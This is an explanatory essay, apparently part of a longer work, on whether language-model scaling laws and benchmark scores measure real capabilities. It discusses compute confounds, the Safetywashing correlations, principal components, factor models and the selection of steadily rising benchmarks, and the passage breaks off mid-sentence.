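A sigmoid can fit the scores of known models closely and still forecast larger models badly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on Delphi, a family of open models trained in the same way at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A standard sigmoid fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a forecast for this model that was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target, only reduced the error to 12 points. Delphi models score close to zero until about 10²² FLOP, and almost any sigmoid can fit scores near zero, including one that rises much too late.

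Van Adrichem and her colleagues got around this by making the test easier. They gave the models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token of the answer, and varied the amount of help, H. They then fitted a single sigmoid to the sum

β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

with extra parameters for the floor and ceiling. Small models that fail on their own can succeed with help, so their scores now contain information about the curve. Using the stronger model's help and only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the new formula forecast the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points. Across this family and several others, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

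The formula also assumes that the effects of help and log compute add, which conjoint measurement can test. If they do, the amount of help that makes up for a tenfold cut in compute should be the same at every level of accuracy, and for Delphi it roughly was. With written hints, the formula differed from the observed scores by about 3 points on average, while curves fitted separately to each model and each level of help differed by less than 2. Some of that difference comes from the separate curves' extra parameters. A stricter test would use only the rankings, which don't depend on the choice of a sigmoid.

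Averages over many tasks are easier to fit than single tasks. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question task, the standard error of its score is 5 points. Over 100 such tasks with independent errors, the standard error of the average is 0.5 points. *EdgeBench* (2026) shows the same effect, though it plots scores against the time a model spends interacting with a task rather than training compute. Its curves for the average of 134 tasks have an R² of at least 0.997, and the fitting error falls as more tasks are averaged. A method's success in forecasting an average is therefore a poor guide to how well it would forecast a single task.

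### How much compute explains

Later researchers mostly stopped assuming that one curve fits all developers. Polo and his colleagues collected scores for 30 model families and allowed the families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skills such as reasoning, but assumed that all families improve at the same rate as their models get larger.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use a single curve per benchmark to describe the best results instead of typical ones. For any amount of compute, the curve gives the score that 98% of models do not exceed. They fitted the curves to thousands of openly available models on six benchmarks and checked them against models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended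 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the 98% boundary kept rising over time, so a forecast based on compute alone became outdated.

The 2-point figure is less impressive when compared with a flat line that ignores compute, which had an average calibration error of 3.6 points against 2.2 for the sigmoid. On a measure that also counts how far models' scores are from the line, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues also required the fitted curve never to fall, so its steady rise is not a finding. The raw scores of base models, which are trained only to predict text, often fell as compute increased.

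Mertens and colleagues find that training compute accounts for 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores. Another 32% to 47%, depending on the sample, comes from differences between individual models that compute, date and developer don't explain. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match a model at the 90th percentile.

For the highest-scoring models, however, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This is plausible, since the compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold in their data, far more than any gain in efficiency. But the figure comes from multiplying log compute by the fitted slope. If companies with more compute also used better data, and the date and developer terms in the regression failed to capture this, the slope would include some of the benefit of the better data.

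### Safety tests that rise with compute

A score can follow compute even when its designers wanted to measure something other than general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on AI safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They first gave each model a general capability score based on its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. To calculate it, they rescaled the results on each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, then found the weighted sum that varies most between models (the first principal component). Among 26 chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark results.

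Next they calculated the rank correlation of each safety benchmark with the capability score and with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means a safer result.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
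| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality as people would judge it | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |

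The ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this test TruthfulQA looks much like another capability benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the results, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. If both of QuALITY's correlations came from the same models, the capability score must also follow compute fairly closely, with a correlation of at least 0.63.

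With 21 models, these figures are imprecise. A correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.92, and the interval would be wider if related models tend to resemble each other. The differences among the top four rows therefore mean little, but the gap between them and the bottom rows is too large to dismiss.

Small changes to a test can decide which group it falls into. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer and another where it does. The first correlates with capability at −0.37 and the second at 0.77. Something similar happens with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A direct measure of calibration error on MMLU correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, but the Brier score, which researchers also use for calibration, correlated at 0.96 because it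 rewards accuracy too.

A high correlation doesn't prove that TruthfulQA fails to measure truthfulness, because more capable models may repeat fewer falsehoods. But the curve against compute would look much the same if the benchmark measured only general knowledge, so we can't tell from the curve which one it measures.

### A correlation produced by dates

Michell's point about criterion evidence, that a correlation raises a question but does not settle it, applies here. Compute is an especially difficult outside variable because so much else changes with it. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer, and their developers tend to have more money, better data and more staff to improve the model after its main training. Even parameter count is a hidden factor in the correlations between benchmarks.

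Suppose compute has no effect on a score at all. Log compute and release date correlate at 0.9 because budgets have grown, and the score correlates with date at 0.9 because developers keep finding better training methods. Put all three variables on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

log compute = 0.9 · date + u
score = 0.9 · date + v

where u and v are unrelated to date and to each other. The correlation between score and compute is the average of their product, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is about as high as the compute correlations of ETHICS and TruthfulQA, although dates may not be the reason for those.

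If we know all three correlations, we can calculate how much of the link between score and compute remains among models of the same date:

(r − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²)

where r is the observed correlation between score and compute. When r is 0.81, nothing remains. When it is 0.85, the remaining correlation is 0.21, which 21 models could not reliably distinguish from zero.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that benchmark scores form rough sigmoids when plotted against time as well as against compute. Pimpale and colleagues tested both compute and date as predictors of later models' scores. For the best models available, the typical error was 11.9 points for a sigmoid in compute and 12.5 for a sigmoid in date. When they first predicted a general capability score and then converted it into benchmark scores, date did better, with an error of 8.2 points against 10.5 for compute.

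A variable can predict scores well without causing them, as release date does, but there is some evidence that compute is more than a proxy for date. When Pimpale and colleagues included all models instead of only the best, the typical error was 10.2 points with compute and 14.6 with date. Companies release small and large models in the same month, and these differ in compute but not in date.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to separate release date from training compute using a leaderboard from July 2026. He extracted a main factor from twelve benchmarks, much like Ren's capability score, and found that release date accounted for about half of its variation. Removing the effect of date reduced this factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among the only 58 models for which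 he had compute figures, removing date lowered the share by 16.5 percentage points, while removing both date and compute lowered it by 9.3. Zhu attributes this to newer models also being larger, so that date and compute split the variation they share.

A test of general ability would be suspect if its scores had no relation to compute. Controlled experiments show that more compute lowers loss, and Chinchilla's results show that lower loss can come with better exam scores. If a 5,000-fold increase in compute left scores on a reasoning test unchanged, the most likely explanations would be noise, a floor or ceiling, or a fault in the test. Comparing scores with compute is therefore more useful for finding bad tests of general ability than for confirming good ones. It can't identify bad tests of bias or sycophancy, because there is no good reason to expect models to improve on those with scale.

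### Stronger evidence than a pooled correlation

The best way to remove the influence of dates is to train models that differ only in compute. The Delphi models come close to this. Every compute budget below the largest has three models trained with different random seeds, so researchers can compare the effect of compute with the effect of chance. When GSM8K scores rise with compute across such models, compute must be the cause because the training recipe stayed the same, but the rise doesn't show what GSM8K measures.

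To find out what a benchmark measures, researchers need to predict which scores should *not* rise with compute, as Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws requires. If TruthfulQA measures something beyond knowledge, knowledge gained from extra compute should raise its scores less than it raises scores on an ordinary quiz. Ren and colleagues found both rising and falling scores, so more compute doesn't raise every score. But they also found it hard to guess in advance which safety benchmarks would be unrelated to capability, so the pattern doesn't confirm a prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that three components capture about 95% of the variation in their six benchmarks, and that only the first rises clearly with compute. Researchers could examine the other two for abilities that don't improve with scale.

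The relation should also hold within families of models as well as across them. In this invented example, it doesn't:

| Family | Compute of small model | Compute of large model | Score of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| 2024 | 10 | 100 | 55% |
| 2025 | 100 | 1,000 | 70% |

Across all six models, score and log compute correlate at 0.85. Yet in every family, the large model used ten times as much compute as the small one and scored no higher. All the improvement came from whatever changed between years. A chart that pools the models would hide this unless it marked the families.

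### Missing and mixed compute figures

The training compute of the leading closed models of 2026 is uncertain. By February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues were already using release dates alone for their main forecasts because developers no longer published the training compute of most frontier models. Outsiders can estimate it, but with the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, an estimate three times too high would raise a forecast of 50% to about 59%. Random errors in these estimates weaken the correlation between compute and accuracy. An analyst who guesses a model's compute partly from its performance would artificially strengthen that correlation.

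Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is also no longer the only large use of compute. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt problems and reward successful answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid to the share of problems solved as this kind of compute grows, excluding the earliest part of training to make the fit more stable. Adding the compute from both stages assumes that an operation yields the same improvement in either. Suppose a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The total doubles, and with the same slope as before, a score of 50% should rise to 56%. If it rises to 75% instead, the model will appear unusually efficient on a chart of total compute, although the difference comes from how the developer divided the compute.

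A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer, so one model can have many scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models across a range of answering budgets. At the largest budget, newer models generally did better. The rank correlation between release date and success was 0.94 on cybersecurity challenges and 0.87 on FrontierMath, but only 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 0.07 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Newer models also gained more from each increase in the budget on some benchmarks but not others. Plotting one point per model requires choosing an answering budget, and a different choice could change the slope of the curve or even the order of the models.

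## Scaling laws fitted across about 100 published models

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, took almost seven times as much compute to train as the much smaller Qwen1.5-4B. Yet BLOOM scores 31% on MMLU and Qwen1.5-4B scores 57%, so no single curve of score against compute can fit them both. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this problem by calculating three numbers for each model from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, then using those numbers instead of compute to predict its scores on other tasks. They call the formulas observational scaling laws because they can be fitted to published models without new training runs.

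They call the three numbers capabilities. Many of their predictions were accurate, which could be because the numbers measure real properties of the models, but a few numbers can also predict many scores for other reasons.

### From a table of scores to three components

The main table lists the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval, and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and Winogrande. For tests of agents, the team added 27 models tuned to follow instructions.

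Ren and colleagues used the first principal component as their capability score. This is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Here is an invented example with two tests, each with an average score of 50.

| Model | Knowledge test | Coding test | First component | Second component |
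|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 36 | −30 | −5 |
| B | 45 | 40 | −10 | 5 |
| C | 61 | 52 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 71 | 72 | 30 | −5 |

The components are

first = 0.8 × (knowledge − 50) + 0.6 × (coding − 50)
second = 0.6 × (knowledge − 50) − 0.8 × (coding − 50)

The squared values of the first component add up to 2,000 and those of the second to 100, so the first accounts for about 95% of the variation. An analyst could drop the second component and still reconstruct the scores fairly well.

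In the real table, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues call the first "general capability" because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They call the second "reasoning" because it gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and they call the third "programming".

Names like these can mislead for every component after the first. The second component measures how much better a model does on one test than on the other, so a model can raise it by getting worse at coding. In the example, model D is best at both tests, but its second component is as low as model A's.

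### Straight lines within a family

If S is a component and C is training compute, the theory requires that within each family f

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

Here ν_f sets where the family starts and θ_f sets how much it gains from more compute. Straight lines fitted the first component with an R² above 0.9 in families with a consistent training recipe. The fits were usually worse for the second and third components.

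Some model families, including Llama 2, have only three models. A line fitted to three points at random heights has an R² above 0.9 about a fifth of the time, so a good fit in these families is weak evidence of a regular trend. Pythia and OPT are a better test because they have eight models each.

A straight line can also come from the mix of benchmarks. Suppose each model in the invented example used ten times the compute of the one before. The first component would rise by exactly 20 each time, even though gains shrink on the knowledge test (22, 16, 10) and grow on the coding test (4, 12, 20). Something similar happens in the real table.

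| Benchmark | Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, from 4 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 27% to 70% | 72% to 86% |
| MMLU | 25% to 26% | 57% to 77% |
| HumanEval | 0% to 12% | 26% to 45% |
| TruthfulQA | 48% to 33% | 47% to 60% |

Pythia improves mostly on HellaSwag, while its MMLU scores stay at chance. Qwen1.5 gains more on MMLU than on HellaSwag. Ruan and colleagues see an advantage in the first component because it keeps rising over at least five orders of magnitude of compute, whereas single benchmarks either start at chance or reach their ceilings. This is an advantage for comparing models, but it also means that a one-unit gain reflects different improvements at the bottom and top of the range, so there's little reason to treat the component as an interval scale of ability.

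### Predicting one score from others

To predict accuracy on a new task, Ruan and his colleagues put the three components into a sigmoid:

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

They then express the sum in brackets as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. For a Persian question-answering task, the fitted formula gives log-odds of 2.32 log₁₀ C − 8.43, with C in units of 10²¹ FLOP. A model equivalent to the smallest Llama 2, at 84 units, should score 2%. With ten times that compute it should score 16%, and with a hundred times, 66%. On a chart with only a few models, this would look like a sudden jump, although the formula has no threshold.

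Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models that had used no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested it on the other 30, so every test required extrapolating to more compute. They also calculated the components from the first group alone, so that no information leaked from the test models. However, they chose to use three components partly because three did best in most of the tests.

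Their first targets came from Wei and his colleagues' list of emergent abilities, and included three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and the Persian questions. For the arithmetic tasks they removed GSM8K from the components and lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter, because otherwise too many of the training models would have had nearly perfect scores. The components predicted roughly where performance would start to rise sharply, even when most of the training models were barely above chance. Forecasts from training compute had much larger errors. The method did less well on another task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

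The second set covered agents, which have to take a long series of actions. Here the team held out the top 10% of models on two benchmarks (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The forecasts were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points higher than those used for fitting, but with so few models tested, this could easily have been luck. When the team held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

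Finally, they predicted the benefit of two prompting methods on GSM8K, again leaving GSM8K itself out of the components. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model sees eight worked examples and reasons step by step. Self-consistency adds a vote, in which the model answers five times and the most common answer counts. The formulas they published imply these scores:

| Training compute of the equivalent Llama 2 model | Plain prompting | Chain of thought | With self-consistency |
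|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 17% | 61% | 66% |
| 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 38% | 92% | 95% |

Chain of thought helps much more as models improve, while voting adds only a few points at any capability level. For both methods, formulas fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' results well.

The best evidence came from testing the formulas on new models. In May 2024 the team published its fitted formulas and committed to testing them four months later. By September it had 20 new models from eight families to test them on, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model in the original table. The formulas extrapolated accurately on the tasks with apparent jumps. The forecasts for plain prompting on GSM8K were slightly off, but still better than forecasts from compute. Nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new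 results, so the test could have failed.

The test supports a narrower claim than the word "forecast" suggests. The method estimates an unknown score from known ones, so the model must already exist. For example, predicting how Llama 3.1 will do at unscrambling words requires its scores on the other benchmarks. Compute is also a weak baseline, as BLOOM and Qwen show. The single benchmark that most resembles the new task would be a harder baseline to beat.

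### Why there is always a first component

If all the benchmarks correlate positively, they must all contribute to the first principal component with the same sign, so finding such a component does not by itself show that there is a general ability. The first component is the weighted sum of scores with the greatest variance, for weights of a fixed overall size. This variance is the total of w_i w_j cov(i, j) over all pairs of benchmarks. When every covariance is positive and the weights have mixed signs, making all the weights positive without changing their sizes increases the total, so the sum with the greatest variance has weights of one sign.

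The size of the component is hardly more informative. If n tests all have the same spread and every pair correlates at r, the first component accounts for a share

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

of the variation. With eight tests and a correlation of 0.77, this comes to 80%, so Ruan's figure mostly restates the fact that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. That fact could have been otherwise, but it has many possible explanations.

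In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson came up with one that involves no general ability at all. He was answering Spearman's theory of general ability. Suppose there are N small, independent skills, each with a variance of 1. Test i draws on a random share p_i of them, and a person's score is the total of their strengths in those skills. Two tests have about N p_i p_j skills in common, which is also their covariance, and the variance of test i is N p_i. Their correlation is therefore

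r = N p_i p_j / √(N p_i × N p_j) = √p_i × √p_j

One general ability would produce exactly this pattern if it correlated with test i at √p_i. For example, two tests that draw on 81% and 49% of the skills will correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A model with a single general ability would fit almost perfectly, even though the skills are all independent of one another.

The same idea can explain much of what Ruan and his colleagues found. Suppose language models learn many thousands of separate skills, and larger training runs teach more of them. If each benchmark draws on a wide mix of these skills, all the scores will rise together, one component will capture most of the variation, and eight scores will predict a ninth. Similarly, a child who knows 60% of the words in a dictionary will know about 60% of any random list from it. Vocabulary size is real and useful, but it counts separate pieces of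 knowledge and doesn't cause the child to know any particular word.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to intervene on the models and see what changes. If there is one general ability, training that improves it should raise every score. Models trained mainly on code suggest that training can also move scores separately. The largest StarCoder base model in the table gets 34% on HumanEval and 47% on HellaSwag, whereas Llama 7B gets 13% and 78%. Code models make up 14 of the 77 rows, and the programming component would probably have been smaller with fewer of them.

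### Other components, same predictions

Even if three numbers are enough, the data don't determine which three. We could replace the first two components in the invented example with their sum and their difference. Any formula that used the old components will make identical predictions from the new ones once its weights are adjusted. The new components will also follow a straight line with log compute if the old ones did, because the sum or difference of two straight lines is also a straight line. So we can't conclude from the predictions or the straight lines that "reasoning" is a real capability and some mixture of reasoning and programming is not.

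Ruan and colleagues came across this freedom when they tried a method that doesn't allow negative weights. It produced a different set of components, two of which correlated with each other, and these also generally rose smoothly with compute.

The formulas don't seem to explain how models do the tasks. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, ten extra points on XWinograd, a multilingual test, add 3.4 to the log-odds of a right answer, while ten extra points on Winogrande, a test of common sense, subtract 0.8. The negative weight presumably doesn't mean that losing common sense makes a model better at subtraction. When a formula's inputs are strongly correlated, it can predict well even if their individual weights make little sense.

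### Removing size from the correlations

Model size could explain what the scores have in common. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tested this using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. Across 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the most difficult BIG-Bench tasks, the average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. He then fitted a sigmoid to each task's scores against the logarithm of parameter count. The average correlation between the residuals was 0.48.

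So model size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains unexplained. Scale may account for part of the rest, because parameter count doesn't reflect how much text a model was trained on. Llama 7B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, but the second was trained with 18 times as much compute and scores 66% on MMLU, compared with 36% for the first.

Kearns next fitted a factor model, which resembles principal component analysis but lets each task have some variation of its own, for instance because of an awkward question format. The first factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share (the communal variance). Kearns sees this factor as a stand-in for model size, but parameter count explained only 47% of the differences between models on it.

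Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, converts the scores to log-odds, with an allowance for guessing, and lets parameter count influence the factors directly. It has two large factors instead of one dominant one, and they account for 41% and 36% of the communal variance. The split came from the conversion rather than from including size, since a version that converted the scores but left size out had two largest factors with 41% and 37%. The conversion is monotone, so it keeps the models in the same order on every task, yet it was enough to turn one dominant ability into two.

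Kearns then tested how well each method predicts scores on a new task. He withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He fitted a formula linking those abilities to the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task, then used it to predict the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error in log-odds units, with and without the task on which all three methods did worst.

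| Method | Error on all 19 tasks | Error without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference came from that one task. Kearns's model won on 12 of 19 tasks. If each task were a coin flip, it would win at least that many 18% of the time. His results therefore don't show that making the capabilities easier to interpret also improves prediction.

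The comparison with size is much clearer, because both methods predict performance better than parameter count does on every task. The tasks share something that predicts performance and that parameter count doesn't capture. It could be reasoning ability, better training data, or practice with multiple-choice questions, the format of all 19 tasks.

A riskier test would name the abilities first and predict which benchmarks belong to each. Kearns describes an attempt by Ilić and Gignac, who took categories such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge from a leading theory of human intelligence. They couldn't get an acceptable fit with these categories, and ended up with a general factor behind every benchmark and one other factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The human categories did not carry over to language models, which is informative because the test allowed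 for that outcome.

### Rival structures for the same answers

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 leaderboard models' answers to individual questions. The table shows four of these structures. The first measure is the error in reproducing the correlations between questions. The second is the chance that, for answers it hadn't seen, a structure gives a higher predicted probability to a right answer than to a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

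| Structure | Error on correlations | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The first and third structures predict unseen answers equally well, although only one of them includes a general ability. The fourth reproduces the correlations best but predicts worst, which suggests that it is fitting noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the third, which reproduces the correlations better than the first, but predictive accuracy alone could not have distinguished the two.

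They also assigned the questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The more flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit for a factor named "mathematics" is weak evidence that the questions behind it have mathematics in common.

The general factor passed a harder check. Hardy and his colleagues repeated the analysis on many random selections of questions, and the factor rose with the logarithm of parameter count at nearly the same rate each time. They measure the stability of such a slope with a reliability index,

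β²/(β² + τ²)

where β is the average slope and τ² is the variance of the slopes around it. The index was 0.97 for the general factor. For raw benchmark scores it was only 0.53, because the benefit of size varied almost as much between benchmarks, contributors and types of model as it amounted to on average. The two figures involve different kinds of variation, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the first resembles the agreement that Regnault found between his air thermometers. Different selections of questions gave the same answer, which suggests that the general factor is a stable feature of these models' results on this leaderboard. Thomson's many small skills would pass the same check, as would any other cause that affects all the questions.

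The top of the ranking changed even though the slope was stable. Models' positions on the general factor correlated at 0.86 with their official positions, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1% when ranked by the general factor. So even the order of the leading models depends on how one combines the scores.

### What the successors put at risk

Sloth, the method by Polo and his colleagues, also relies on a few shared skills but uses one slope for all model families. Ruan's version gives each family its own slope, so it needs at least two models to draw a family's line. Sloth can predict the scores of a family's larger models from one small model, and it is the bolder theory in this respect because those predictions can turn out wrong. Success would show that all families share a slope, but the skills could still be mixed in other ways without changing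 the forecasts.

More recently, Truong, Tu and colleagues modelled performance on single questions in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (ICML 2026). They use an item response model, which explains a language model's chance of answering a question correctly by the language model's ability and features of the question, such as its difficulty. They applied it to 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Estimating the chance of success separately for every version on every question would require about 249 million estimates, but estimating one ability per version and one difficulty per question requires only about 44,000. They also use the probabilities that language models assign to answers, which contain more information than a mark of right or wrong.

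Such a large reduction imposes a constraint that the data could have violated. If each question has a fixed difficulty, a question that is harder than another for weak models should also be harder for strong ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize questions with an inserted "not" would break this rule, because larger models did worse on them for a while.

Truong and colleagues report that abilities estimated in this way accurately forecast performance on other benchmarks with the same measurement objective. This is closer to a test of what the scores measure, because a skill specific to one benchmark would not carry over to others. But evidence for a specifically mathematical ability, for example, would also require the forecasts to be clearly less accurate on benchmarks with a different objective.

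## Smooth curves produced by selection and averaging

Regularity can come from the method, as it did with Hardy and colleagues' randomly grouped questions. A curve of scores can also become smooth, with no change in what any model can do, when researchers keep only the tests whose scores follow a regular trend, report only the best results, or average over problems whose scores follow different trends.

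### Keeping the benchmarks that rise

Developers often choose training data by training a small model on each candidate dataset and comparing the scores. These models are trained on so little text that many benchmarks don't distinguish between them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran into this problem when it built FineWeb, a large collection of English web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists the team's three conditions for selecting benchmarks. Scores had to differ little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset, rise steadily or almost steadily during training, and beat guessing. The team chose eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, Winogrande and MMLU.

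*Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* sets numerical thresholds for these conditions in nine other languages. The Hugging Face team collected 185 tasks and trained 49 models to test them. A task counted as steadily improving if the average rank correlation between training step and score was at least 0.5. It counted as quiet if its average final score was more than 20 times the typical spread between models that differed only in their random seed. A task with an average score of 40% would pass if that spread was below 2 points. The team also looked for scores above chance and for a ranking of models that stayed stable from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to the next.

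About half the tasks failed the filter, which left 96. No Thai reasoning task passed. For Chinese, the team tried four versions of XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, before one passed. It was also the only version written by native speakers, so in this case the filter probably selected better questions.

If a task's scores were pure noise, independent from one checkpoint to the next, they would reach a correlation of 0.5 over 30 checkpoints only about once in 400 runs, so noise rarely passes the filter. But the filter also removes tasks on which models really do stand still, fluctuate or get worse. This invented example shows how removing them affects an average.

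| Task | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 26% | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 37% | 43% | 40% |
| D | 48% | 45% | 37% | 30% |
| Average of all four | 36% | 39% | 43% | 45% |
| Average of A and B | 28% | 37% | 46% | 55% |

Dropping C and D triples the total gain and makes the average rise in a perfectly straight line, even though the model is the same in both rows.

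Other teams have selected benchmarks in much the same way. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which presents a small Hindi language model, dropped TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks for high noise or a weak relation to training progress, and reports that the remaining ones give smooth, monotonic curves. TruthfulQA scores fell as Pythia models grew, and keeping only benchmarks with rising scores would hide such declines, including the one on NeQA.

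### Why a good development benchmark may be a poor measure

Selecting tests this way makes sense for choosing training data, because a team can't reliably compare two datasets on a very noisy test or on one where every small model scores at chance. Hugging Face says that harder tasks, such as mathematics, are useful but unsuitable for this stage of training.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks help with such decisions. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. If models' scores range from 30% to 40% and the standard deviation for one model is half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10/0.5, or 20.

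They then compared this ratio with decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Across benchmarks, the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Noise alone accounted for 43% of the variation in a scaling law's error when predicting the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, the 16 subtasks with the highest ratios gave slightly higher decision accuracy than the full test.

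These results show that low-noise benchmarks are useful, but decision accuracy measures only how well small models' scores on a benchmark, such as MMLU, predict large models' ranking on the same benchmark. Children's shoe sizes would also do well by this standard, since sizes at age five predict who will have larger shoes at ten, regardless of what shoe size is taken to indicate. Heineman and colleagues acknowledge that their account of signal assumes that the models really differ in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

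A noisy test can't measure anything well, so there should be some connection between a high ratio and good questions. Heineman and colleagues looked for one among MMLU's 57 subtasks. Of the 20 subtasks with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about 7 there, so this is only weak evidence that a low ratio indicates bad questions.

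The choice of metric can also make a curve smoother. On MBPP, a programming test, Heineman and colleagues replaced the share of problems solved with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, measured per byte of text. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and decision accuracy rose from 68% to 95%. This helps developers because small models solve few of the problems but differ in how close they come to solving them. It also means a researcher looking for a smooth curve can choose among metrics as well as tasks.

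*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes newer models in the OLMo family, contains a clear example of an average becoming steadier but covering less of what the team cared about. The team used the ratio to decide which benchmarks to include in its averages. It removed BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. It also excluded CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's input or output, from one average because it was too noisy, though the team said it measures a "relevant and unique capability".

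When a team chooses benchmarks for their steady curves, the steadiness can't count as evidence that the benchmarks measure reasoning or knowledge, because any benchmark without a steady curve would have been left off the chart. A test that measured only familiarity with common phrases could meet all of Hugging Face's conditions, since models learn common phrases steadily too. To show that the chosen tests measure what their names suggest, researchers need evidence that wasn't used to choose them.

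### The best of many tries

Selection can also happen after testing. Suppose every model has the same ability and scores vary only by luck, following a normal distribution. The expected best score still rises with the number of models tested.

| Models tested so far | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best if the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 3 |
|---|---|---|
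| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 69.7 |

If the number of models tested grows tenfold each year, the record rises every year although nothing has improved. A chart that shows only the record holders makes this hard to notice. The second model has a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on, so a thousand models produce on average

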